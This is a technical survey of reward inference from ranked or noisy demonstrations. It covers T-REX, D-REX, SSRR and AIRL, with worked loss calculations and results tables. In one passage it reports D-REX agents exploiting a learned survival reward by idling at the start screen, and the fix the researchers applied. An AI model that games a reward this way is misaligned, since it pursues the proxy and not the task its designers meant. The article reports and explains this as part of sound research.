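# Soft labels, fitted performance curves and latent rankings as alternatives to strict orderings in reward inference

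## Inferring a reward from trajectories of unequal quality

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent was trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation a number, with higher numbers where things are going better. Reward functions are hard to write by hand, but an engineer who has a good one can give it to a standard training algorithm and get behavior that scores well on it, possibly better than anything in the record.

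The trajectories used to infer a reward are often poor, because people demonstrate tasks clumsily and half-trained programs play games badly. A common remedy is to tell the learner which of two trajectories is better. Most of the core experiments with this remedy date from 2019 to 2021 and use simulated robots and Atari games. These experiments left researchers disagreeing about what form the extra information should take: a strict "A is better than B", a graded label, a curve that relates quality to a measurable index, or a ranking that the learner infers for itself.

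The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A policy is a way of acting: for each state it gives a probability to each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. (Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The comparison methods mostly leave it out.)

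A reward model is the learner's estimate of the unknown reward. It is usually a neural network $\hat r_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that maps a state to a number. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory A is the trajectory's predicted return, $\hat R(A)$. In benchmark tasks, the experimenters know the true reward but hide it during learning and use it afterward to evaluate the result.

### Why a flawed demonstrator gets copied

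Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning takes trajectories from a demonstrator, without comparing them, and looks for a reward function under which they are close to the best behavior available. Suppose a simulated robot should run forward as fast as it can, but the demonstrator only trots. A reward that peaks at trotting speed fits the demonstration perfectly, and better than the true reward does, because trotting is a mistake under the true reward. An agent trained on the fitted reward will therefore trot. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, describe the usual approach as a search for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, and propose looking instead for one that explains why some are better than others.

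Relaxing the assumption that the demonstrator is perfect helps only a little. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, explain that maximum-margin methods assume optimal demonstrations, while maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods allow for a demonstrator who errs at random. The latter methods can tolerate slight faults, but they generally cannot produce a policy much better than the data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, trace the difficulty to maximum likelihood itself, which tends to assign high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often, whether or not it served the demonstrator's goal.

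Even a perfect demonstrator leaves the reward ambiguous, because infinitely many reward functions make any given policy optimal. One of them, as *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) notes, is the null reward, which is zero everywhere and so makes all behavior equally good. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a small example with one starting state and three exits, one good, one mediocre and one terrible. The expert takes the good one. A reward of 1 for that exit and 0 for the others reproduces the expert's behavior exactly, but it does not distinguish the mediocre exit from the terrible one. If the good exit later closes, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the terrible one. A ranking of all three trajectories would show that the terrible exit is worse than the mediocre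 one. Any strict comparison also rules out the null reward, which gives every trajectory the same return.

Rankings can also show which changes improve behavior. If a trot ranks above a walk and a walk above standing still, a reward that rises with speed fits the data, and the behavior that maximizes it is a run, which nobody recorded. Extrapolation means learning a reward whose optimal behavior is better than any trajectory in the data, though Brown, Goo and Niekum also use a weaker standard, beating the average demonstration. Something similar happens in language models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small model was trained on pairs of responses that differed in how many bold sections they contained. When both responses had fewer sections than the model normally wrote, direct imitation of the preferred one lowered the model's count, while training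 on the preference raised it.

However, extrapolation is not guaranteed to work, because a reward that rises up to a trot and then falls also agrees with the ranking. Kim and colleagues prove that a ranking-based estimator can keep a fixed error even when their own method recovers suitable rewards almost exactly from the same data. They also note that a ranking does not help when two demonstrators are equally good at different tasks.

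### The pairwise logistic loss

To train a reward model on comparisons, one needs a formula that turns two predicted returns into a probability. The standard choice is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(A)-\hat R(B))}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that A wins the comparison. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and psychologists know a more general form as the Luce-Shepard rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who used it to train deep networks from human judgments, compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. The pairwise logistic loss for a comparison that A won is $-\log P(A \succ B)$, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the sum of these losses over all pairs small.

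Say the model currently predicts a return of 3 for A and 2 for B. The gap is 1, so the model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The gradient raises A's predicted return and lowers B's, each with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. Later in training the gap may have grown to 4. The probability is then 0.98, and the pair has almost no further effect. Things look different if the record wrongly names B as the winner:

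| Predicted gap, A minus B | Probability that A wins | Loss if the record names A | Loss if the record names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The more probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the larger the loss from a wrong label, and the more strongly the resulting gradient pushes the model away from what it has learned.

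The formula uses only the difference between the two returns. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, likewise describes training the reward models behind today's language models as logistic regression on reward differences, which produces a proxy rather than an absolute measure. A strict label also doesn't indicate how much better one trajectory is than the other. The loss keeps falling as the gap between their returns widens and never reaches zero, so the final gap between A and B depends on the other pairs, the network and any penalty the designer puts on large values.

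Christiano and colleagues wrote the loss in a slightly more general form,

$$-\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)$$

in which $\mu$ is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B, and one half for a tie. A strict ordering uses only 0 and 1. A soft label can take any value in between.

### Where the order comes from

The most direct source is human judgment. Contractors in the 2017 experiments watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. That is not much time for one task, but it requires a person who can tell good behavior from bad.

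The order in which a learner produces trajectories during training can replace a person's ranking of them. Jacq and colleagues imagine Bob, who speaks no Japanese and can't be told the rules, watching Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob can see what Alice stops doing and what she does more of. If her play improves over time, he can infer her goal from these changes, and he may end up playing better than she does. Jacq and colleagues' method infers from each improvement the reward that would have produced it. Brown and colleagues instead used the order directly in the pairwise loss of T-REX, their method for learning rewards from ranked trajectories. They saved copies of a simulated robot's policy during training and ranked the trajectories from earliest to latest. In most of their test settings, the results were comparable to those from the true ranking.

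The third source, the level of injected noise, needs neither a judge nor a learner under observation. Brown, Goo and Niekum used it in D-REX, a method that makes its own rankings. They first trained a network to predict the demonstrator's actions, which gives a cloned policy $\pi$ about as good as the average demonstration. Then they spoiled it by degrees. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the spoiled policy is

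$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s)=\eta\,U(a)+(1-\eta)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution over actions. At each step the agent acts at random with probability $\eta$ and follows the clone otherwise. A random action can happen to match the clone's choice, so in a game with four buttons and $\eta = 0.5$, a clone that always has one favorite still presses it 62.5% of the time. Trajectories made with less noise rank above trajectories made with more. For Atari, Brown, Goo and Niekum used five noise levels with 20 trajectories each, enough for 4,000 pairs with different noise levels, without a single human label.

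The argument for trusting this order is that noisier trajectories should contain more mistakes. If the clone picks the best action with probability $\beta$ in every state, and there are many actions to choose from, a trajectory of $T$ steps at noise level $\eta$ contains on average $T(1-\beta(1-\eta))$ wrong actions. With $T = 1000$ and $\beta = 0.6$, that is 400 wrong actions with no noise, 700 at $\eta = 0.5$ and 1,000 at $\eta = 1$. On two robot tasks and seven Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that average performance fell almost steadily as noise rose. But this count ignores that some mistakes reduce performance more than others.

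### A bad index and a bad label

That gap between counting mistakes and measuring their cost is one way for an order to go wrong: the index fails to track quality. The data are then non-monotonic, meaning that quality sometimes moves against the index. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give the example of a robot that stands idle for the first two seconds. Noise during those seconds does little harm, while the same noise in the middle of a maneuver does a lot. They also point out that some policies are worse than random. A robot that should run forward but runs backward earns less than one that twitches on the spot, so noise would presumably improve it. (D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random.)

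In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues tried replacing noise with a penalty on the size of the network's weights, expecting a heavier penalty to give a worse policy. That order failed in the example they used to explain poor results on one simulated robot, where the policy did well at penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10.

Training time has the same weakness. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, argue that many learning algorithms do not improve constantly and that people make mistakes as they learn. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that, in more complex domains, performance may not decline steadily as noise increases. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, still ranked trajectories by noise to teach robot boats capture-the-flag, but discarded every pair whose label contradicted the game's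 score or outcome.

Individual pairs can also be mislabeled even when the index is sound, with the worse trajectory recorded as the winner. Human judges make such errors. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare Atari trajectories and took the most common of six answers for each pair, and the resulting labels were between 63% and 88% accurate, depending on the game. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by including in their model a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Automatic rankings produce mislabeled pairs too. Noise lowers return on average, but a noisy trajectory can still outscore a clean one by chance. And T-REX trains on short excerpts labeled according to the full trajectories, so a dull stretch of a good game may be labeled better than the best moments of a bad one.

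*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports the worst figures. It checked human labels for two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the true reward, more than the 50% expected from random labels. The judges may have been applying a standard of their own, but such labels would still mislead a learner whose target is the benchmark's reward.

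The two faults need separate treatment, as a small example shows. Suppose five snapshots of a learner have true average returns of 10, 20, 30, 15 and 40, in order. Ranking later snapshots above earlier ones gets two of the ten snapshot pairs backwards, both because of the slump at the fourth. With 20 trajectories per snapshot, each earning its snapshot's average return, that makes 800 wrong labels out of 4,000. A careless judge who errs at random on a fifth of the pairs also makes about 800 errors, but further opinions on the same pairs will correct most of them. The slump's errors all rank the fourth snapshot too high, and recording more trajectories from the same snapshots reproduces them in the same proportion. A bad index can also mislead a method that never forms pairs.

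Real judges fall between these extremes. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models non-experts whose mistakes also cluster, but in comparisons between similar trajectories.

There are four main approaches to inferring a reward from trajectories of unequal quality. Strict-ordering methods, such as T-REX and D-REX, use binary labels with a pairwise logistic loss and rely on many correct comparisons to outweigh the wrong ones. Soft-label methods replace each binary label with a target between 0 and 1, so that the label can distinguish a near-tie from a large difference in quality. SSRR, the 2020 method of Chen and colleagues, doesn't use comparisons. It fits a noise-performance curve, which gives the expected return at each level of noise, to proxy returns (rough estimates from a first reward model), and then trains a new reward model to match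 the curve. The fourth approach treats the true ranking as latent and infers it along with the reward. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a related idea, modeling wrong labels in language-model training as Bradley-Terry judgments that were corrupted afterward.

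## The case for keeping a strict ordering

Soft labels, performance curves and latent rankings all require more than a judgment that A is better than B. A strict ordering has no units, so nobody has to decide whether a run was worth 60 points or 70. Orderings also take little effort to produce, and when some comparisons are wrong, enough correct ones can outweigh them.

### What an order is enough for

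Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, make the most general recent argument that scale is unnecessary. They study reward models that help a language model choose among candidate responses. To choose the best candidate, the reward model only has to put the candidates in the right order. For any two responses with true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, they require

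$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0$$

and call this property order consistency. If the true rewards of three responses are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 1, 10 and 11 do the job perfectly. On this view even the Bradley-Terry formula is optional. As an alternative, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's score as the reward.

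Proponents of strict orderings claim that order is sufficient for one-off choices, such as picking from a set of sampled responses. In a game or a robot task, however, return is a sum over many steps, and ranking the states correctly does not guarantee that their sums are ranked correctly. Suppose one route earns rewards of 2, 2 and 2 while another earns 5, 0 and 0. The first is better, by 6 to 5. Squaring the reward of every state keeps the states in the same order, but the second route now wins by 25 to 12. A learner for such tasks therefore has to order whole returns correctly. The pairwise logistic loss trains it to do this when the loss compares sums, though the order of returns still does not determine the size of the gaps between them.

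Researchers used rankings this way before deep networks became dominant. Castro, Li and Zhang wrote up one such method in 2011 and published it in 2019 as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, the source of the three exits example. They sort demonstrators into ranks and describe each demonstrator by how often it encounters certain features of the environment. Their algorithm then looks for feature weights that score every rank above the one below, with the widest possible margins between neighboring ranks.

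Castro and colleagues tested their method on one month of weekday GPS records from taxis in Hangzhou, China. They ranked the drivers by the share of the day each spent without a passenger, so nobody had to judge the driving, and took ten drivers from each of three ranks. The resulting reward marked the airport as a good place to find passengers, even though the best drivers did not go there especially often.

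### T-REX, step by step

T-REX replaces the chosen features with a neural network and the margins with the pairwise logistic loss. It starts from trajectories ranked from worst to best. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved a copy of it every five updates and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 steps from each copy. They kept only the worst 9 to 40 of these, depending on the test, and ranked them by true return. For each of eight Atari games, they used 12 full episodes.

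Twelve trajectories give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a deep network. T-REX gets more training data by picking two trajectories at random, cutting a short snippet from each and labeling the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. Snippets lasted 50 steps in the robot tasks. Two trajectories of 1,000 steps contain about 900,000 different pairs of such snippets, but these overlap so heavily that they are equivalent to far fewer independent comparisons. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 snippet pairs for each robot network and 6,000 for most games.

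On Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced the label errors that snippets introduce by starting the snippet from the better game no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This prevents comparisons between the late stages of a bad game and the opening of a good one. It also favors rewards that rise as a game progresses. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on short snippets scored no points, so for that game the researchers used whole trajectories with some frames dropped.

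The network then trains on these snippet pairs. On Atari, the researchers covered the on-screen score so that the network could not read it. The learned reward has no natural scale, so it needs rescaling before a new agent learns by trial and error to maximize it. For the games, Brown and colleagues used a logistic function to map each state's reward to a value between 0 and 1. Like the squaring above, this transforms the reward state by state, so it can in principle change which of two trajectories ranks higher.

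The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration. A running robot called HalfCheetah covered 46.9 units of distance after learning from trajectories that never exceeded about 12.5. But the agent scored nothing in Hero, and a four-legged robot called Ant reached only 7.3 units in one test, against 54.6 for the best demonstration. The Atari figures are the best of three training runs, so an average run would score lower.

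T-REX needed few labels. It used at most 66 comparisons per game, whereas an earlier system that combined demonstrations with human-style feedback used 3,400. The earlier system's demonstrations were also 38 times better on average, yet T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games that both systems played.

### D-REX and the argument from ambiguity

D-REX does not need the 66 comparisons either, because it takes its labels from the noise levels. It leaves pairs from the same level unlabeled and is otherwise the same as T-REX.

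For the robots, Brown and colleagues started from a single demonstration and recorded five trajectories at each of 20 noise levels. They discarded any pair whose levels were less than 0.3 apart, which removes 85 of the 190 combinations of levels, and reported that this stabilized training. Sun and colleagues give a reason to expect that, because they assume that judges err more often when two responses are close in quality. In their worked example, a tenfold increase in the variance of response quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 84%, so comparing items that are far apart is an easy way to get an order with fewer errors.

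On Atari, D-REX often learned a small positive reward for merely staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it indefinitely. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four trajectories of doing nothing and ranking them last, which brought a little human knowledge into an otherwise automatic ranking.

With that addition, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all but Pong. On HalfCheetah its return was 973, against 188 for the demonstration. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, its average return was 2,072 against 1,168, but the standard deviation was 1,574 and a standard imitation method did better. To check whether D-REX had only learned to reward long games, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a flat reward of 1 per step. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong. These results, too, are the best of three runs.

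The D-REX paper also has a theoretical argument for why rankings should help. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. Write $\Phi_A$ for the features added up along trajectory A. The statement that A is better than B then becomes

$$w\cdot(\Phi_A-\Phi_B)>0$$

Ranking one policy above another makes a flat cut through the space of possible reward weights, and only the weights on one side remain. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume left after all the cuts. Knowing only which policy is optimal gives the cuts that compare it with every other policy. A full ranking adds the cuts that compare the inferior policies with each other, so it can never leave more ambiguity and will often leave less.

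They also estimate how fast the volume shrinks. If each comparison is a random cut, it removes on average half of the remaining wrong candidates, so $k$ comparisons leave a fraction $1/2^k$ of them. Removing 99% takes seven comparisons.

A real ranking of twelve trajectories gives less information than 66 independent comparisons would, because some of its comparisons follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C rules out nothing new. Twelve trajectories can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so if all orders are equally likely beforehand, learning the right one is equivalent to halving the possibilities about 29 times rather than 66. That is still a lot of information for one sorted list. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random cuts from the true reward in practice, and they offer noise injection as a substitute that produces varied comparisons.

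Less ambiguity matters because of another of their results. The learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than

$$\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's behavior is from optimal behavior. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest reward error of 0.01, the second term is 2, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would total 100. The guarantee does not apply when the demonstrator is already nearly perfect.

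### Why wrong comparisons can wash out

The geometric argument assumes that every comparison is correct, since a single wrong one would rule out the true reward. The logistic loss only penalizes the model for contradicting a label, so the correct labels around a wrong one can outweigh it.

A mistake in a ranking usually reverses few pairs. The 12 trajectories form 66 pairs, and swapping two neighbors reverses only one of them. Moving the best trajectory to last place, about the worst error possible for a single item, reverses 11 and leaves 55 correct. But those 11 are all the pairs that include the best trajectory, so the learner has to rely on its resemblance to the second- and third-best trajectories.

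Random errors distort the ranking less. Suppose a judge errs on a random 20% of the pairs. The best trajectory should win all 11 of its comparisons and will win 8.8 on average. The runner-up will average 8.2 wins, and so on down to 2.2 for the worst. The standard deviation of each count is about 1.3, so trajectories next to each other in the true order will often swap places, but the best and the worst almost never will.

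The same thing holds for a single pair. Say that judges favor A over B with probability $p$, and that a fault then flips a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels at random. The record will favor A with probability

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

which rearranges to

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive and A stays the favorite, though its lead shrinks. At a flip rate of 20%, a true gap of 1 in predicted return looks like a gap of 0.57, and a gap of 4 looks like 1.32. Flips at this rate therefore distort the spacing between options without changing their order. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they favor the wrong option, as the human labels for the pen-holding hand did.

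Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested random errors on a much larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a large reward model as the source of truth, had it label 300,000 pairs of language-model responses and trained smaller reward models on the labels. In one version, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the error-free labels. The quality of the responses that the small models selected still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as it had with error-free labels. For the smallest model, that curve explained 95% of the variation, down from 99%.

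No response appeared in more than one sampled pair, so the network had to average out the errors across different responses. But a good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, not how much the errors reduced quality. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. Bradley-Terry errors are also mild, because they fall mostly on near-ties and the better response is always more likely to win.

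### How T-REX coped with wrong rankings

Brown and colleagues ran three noise tests on T-REX in 2019. In the most controlled one, they ranked the nine worst Hopper trajectories and repeatedly swapped randomly chosen adjacent trajectories in the ranking. They measured noise as the share of pairs in the wrong order and ran each noise level nine times. Performance held up until about 15% of the 36 pairs, or roughly five, were in the wrong order, and then declined gradually.

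The experiment's design favors T-REX because swapping neighbors in the ranking first confuses trajectories of similar quality, where a mistake does the least harm. It takes many swaps to put a bad trajectory above a good one, whereas a judge who errs on a random 15% of pairs would sometimes rank the worst trajectory above the best.

The second test used the online workers' labels for the Atari demonstrations. Brown and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear winner, which left between 54 and 59 labels per game. The main text of their paper gives accuracies of 63% to 88%, but the appendix also lists Enduro, at 58.6%.

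| Game | Correct crowd labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
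| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

With the crowd's labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed on Hero even with the true ranking, so the crowd's errors can explain at most two of the three losses, those on Pong and Enduro. Label accuracy alone predicts little here, since T-REX did well on Beam Rider with more than a third of the labels wrong but badly on Pong with a fifth wrong. Which pairs the workers got wrong presumably matters as much as how many. Only the best of three runs was reported, so luck in training may also explain some of the differences.

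For the third test, Brown and colleagues ranked the robot trajectories by training time. HalfCheetah covered 51, 55 and 155 units in its three settings, close to the 47, 62 and 143 it covered under the true ranking. Hopper lost about 30% of its distance in two settings and gained slightly in the third. Ant fell from 7.3 to 1.3 in the setting where it had already failed. The ranking errors in this test came only from the learner's uneven progress, so the test shows that training time worked as an index for these learners, but it is weaker evidence of how many errors T-REX can tolerate.

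### Where the case weakens

All of this needs a ranking that is mostly right. Castro and colleagues said in their early work that their method's performance depends directly on the quality of the ranking it receives. Their algorithm tolerates some misplaced demonstrators, at a penalty. But when they turned from finding passengers to finding good routes through the city, they struggled to construct a sound ranking. They report that removing the demonstrators with the largest penalties greatly improved the output, but they give no figures. That remedy works when a few demonstrators stand out against an otherwise sound order, but not when the order itself is bad.

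Accurate comparisons can also produce a wrong ranking. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by their test results, gives an example with three policies. The first earns 1 with probability 0.3 and the second earns 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise earn 0. The third is steadier and averages 0.85. If it earns close to 0.85 every time, the second policy beats it in 70% of direct comparisons despite a lower average. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the second policy first, and more data only reduces the estimated uncertainty about that ranking. The problem arises when comparisons of single outcomes are used to rank policies. D-REX largely avoids it because its labels depend on the noise level rather than on which outcome happened to be better.

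Kim and colleagues' proof that a ranking-based estimator can keep a fixed error also starts from correct comparisons. It uses a single decision among three actions, only the first of which has any true value. A good demonstrator always takes the first action and a bad one always takes the third. Two identical middling demonstrators nearly always take the second and occasionally the first. The estimator sees three comparisons, which rank the good demonstrator and each middling one above the bad one.

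Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, so the estimator divides a fixed total among the actions. Reward on the second action helps explain two comparisons, while reward on the first helps mainly with one. If the middling demonstrators take the first action 5% of the time, the total loss is 1.65 with all the reward on the first action and 1.35 with all of it on the second. The estimator therefore puts all the reward on the second action, and the truly best action gets zero, which is the largest error possible on their scale.

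The result depends on the omission of two comparisons between the good demonstrator and a middling one. Adding them, with the same 5% figure, reverses the outcome and puts the entire budget on the first action, however many copies of the middling demonstrator there are. T-REX draws its pairs from a complete ranking, so its data would normally include these comparisons. The result also depends on the fixed budget. Without one, a network could satisfy all three original comparisons by rating the first and second actions far above the third, although the data would not show which of those two is better. The counterexample is therefore a warning about incomplete sets of comparisons, in which a frequent mediocre behavior is repeatedly preferred to something terrible and never compared with anything good.

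## The case for fitting a performance curve and regressing the reward onto it

D-REX injects the noise itself, so the exact share of random actions in each trajectory is known, perhaps 5% for one and 90% for another, but its pairwise loss uses only which share is smaller. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues object that this reduces interval data, in which the distances between values are meaningful, to an order. Their alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first estimates how fast performance falls as noise rises and then trains a reward model to reproduce that fall.

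### The midpoint theorem

A short theorem supports the objection. Take three trajectories with noise levels $\eta_1<\eta_2<\eta_3$, and call their predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. The least noisy trajectory should win both its comparisons, and the noisiest should lose both. Now hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed and look for the $r_2$ that makes the pairwise logistic loss smallest. The comparison between the first and third trajectories does not involve $r_2$, so the part of the loss that matters is

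$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\right)$$

Lowering $r_2$ reduces the first term, and raising it reduces the second. The two effects balance when

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_1-r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_2-r_3}}$$

which requires the two gaps to be equal, so that

$$r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

The loss no longer contains the noise levels. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of trajectories, one with 0%, 50% and 100% noise and the other with 0%, 1% and 100%. In both sets, the loss puts the middle trajectory halfway between the other two. But a policy that takes a random action once in a hundred steps should usually perform almost as well as one that never does, and much better than one that acts at random half the time.

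Chen and colleagues also repeat a more general criticism by Bobu and colleagues, who argue that Luce's choice rule does not suit robot trajectories because these vary continuously and often resemble each other. The usual problem with the rule is that adding a near-copy of one option to a menu takes too much probability away from the others. This matters less here because every comparison involves exactly two trajectories.

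### How far the theorem applies

The proof fixes the two end returns because otherwise the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gaps widen. This does little harm, since the midpoint is optimal whatever the end values are. The assumption that training can move the three returns independently is more doubtful.

A reward model scores every state with the same network, so it can't adjust each trajectory's score independently. In a run of 1,000 steps, 1% noise means about ten random actions. Unless one of them topples the robot, the trajectory passes through much the same states as a noise-free one, and the network could place it halfway down only by giving very different rewards to nearly identical states. Brown and colleagues also penalize large weights when they train D-REX on robot tasks, which discourages such abrupt changes in reward. The 1% trajectory will therefore tend to score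 close to the noise-free one, even though the loss alone would move it to the middle.

This example could not arise in Brown and colleagues' robot experiments with D-REX, because they discarded pairs with similar noise levels. In a set with 0%, 1% and 100% noise, that rule removes the comparison between the first two trajectories. The remaining labels only rank each of them above the random one, so the loss does not push their rewards apart. Brown and colleagues also spaced the noise levels evenly on the robot tasks and almost evenly on Atari, where they used 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

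When noise levels are evenly spaced, the theorem amounts to claiming that D-REX favors a straight-line decline in performance. Chen and colleagues prove it for three trajectories and present this as the general case, but it doesn't hold exactly for four. If the first and last trajectories' returns are 6 apart, the loss is smallest when the successive gaps are about 1.94, 2.11 and 1.94. If they are only 2 apart, the best gaps are about 0.40, 1.20 and 0.40.

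The second trajectory should beat two others and lose to only one, which shifts it toward the top, while the third shifts toward the bottom. When the returns are far apart, comparisons between distant trajectories have almost no influence, and the spacing becomes nearly even. So the loss pushes the returns toward roughly equal steps, but the network can override this. The harm depends on how uneven the true decline is.

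### How performance falls as noise rises

To measure the decline, Chen and colleagues trained agents on the true reward in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, then replaced a growing share of the agents' actions with random ones. They used five noise levels for Atari and 20 for the robots, and repeated the exercise with agents from three training algorithms. They found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with four parameters, describes the results well:

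$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

Here $c$ sets the height of the drop and $y_0$ sets the floor. The curve is halfway down at noise level $x_0$, and $k$ determines how steep it is. If $c$ is positive, a falling curve has a negative $k$. The curve either rises or falls over the whole range of noise levels.

Suppose that $c=3000$, $y_0=0$, $x_0=0.3$ and $k=-10$. The expected return is then 2,858 without noise, 2,844 at 1% noise, 358 at 50% and 3 at 100%. The midpoint between the returns at 0% and 100% noise is 1,430, which is about half the correct value for the 1% trajectory and about four times the correct value for the 50% one.

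Chen and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. Across all tasks and agents, the sigmoid's $R^2$ averaged 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The curve D-REX assumes, presumably a straight line, averaged 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

The Atari part of this result is weak evidence for the sigmoid, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can closely fit almost any five points that fall steadily. The robot tasks, with 20 levels each, are a better test. The agents were also fully trained, whereas SSRR has to work with policies that imitate poor demonstrations, so their performance has less room to fall. But the straight line's low and variable score suggests that performance falls unevenly in at least some tasks, and that the unevenness differs from task to task.

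### A first reward from AIRL

In practice the true returns are unknown, so SSRR estimates the curve from proxy returns. In its first phase, SSRR learns a reward and a policy from the demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

AIRL trains two networks against each other. One is a policy. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrator rather than from the policy. It has the form

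$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes the action and $f$ is a learned function that doubles as the reward. The policy trains to maximize $f$, which makes its behavior more like the demonstrator's. The discriminator then trains on the new behavior, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose, for example, that in some state the demonstrator presses a button 60% of the time and the policy presses it 20% of the time. If the two visit the state equally often, a press comes from the demonstrator with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The discriminator outputs 0.75 when $e^f=0.6$, so the reward $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of pressing.

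Fu and colleagues show that this holds in general at the optimum. They assume that the demonstrator is optimal, so $f$ measures how good each action is, but with a flawed demonstrator it measures only how typical the action is. For example, if a robot trots 90% of the time and sprints 1% of the time, trotting earns −0.11 and sprinting earns −4.61.

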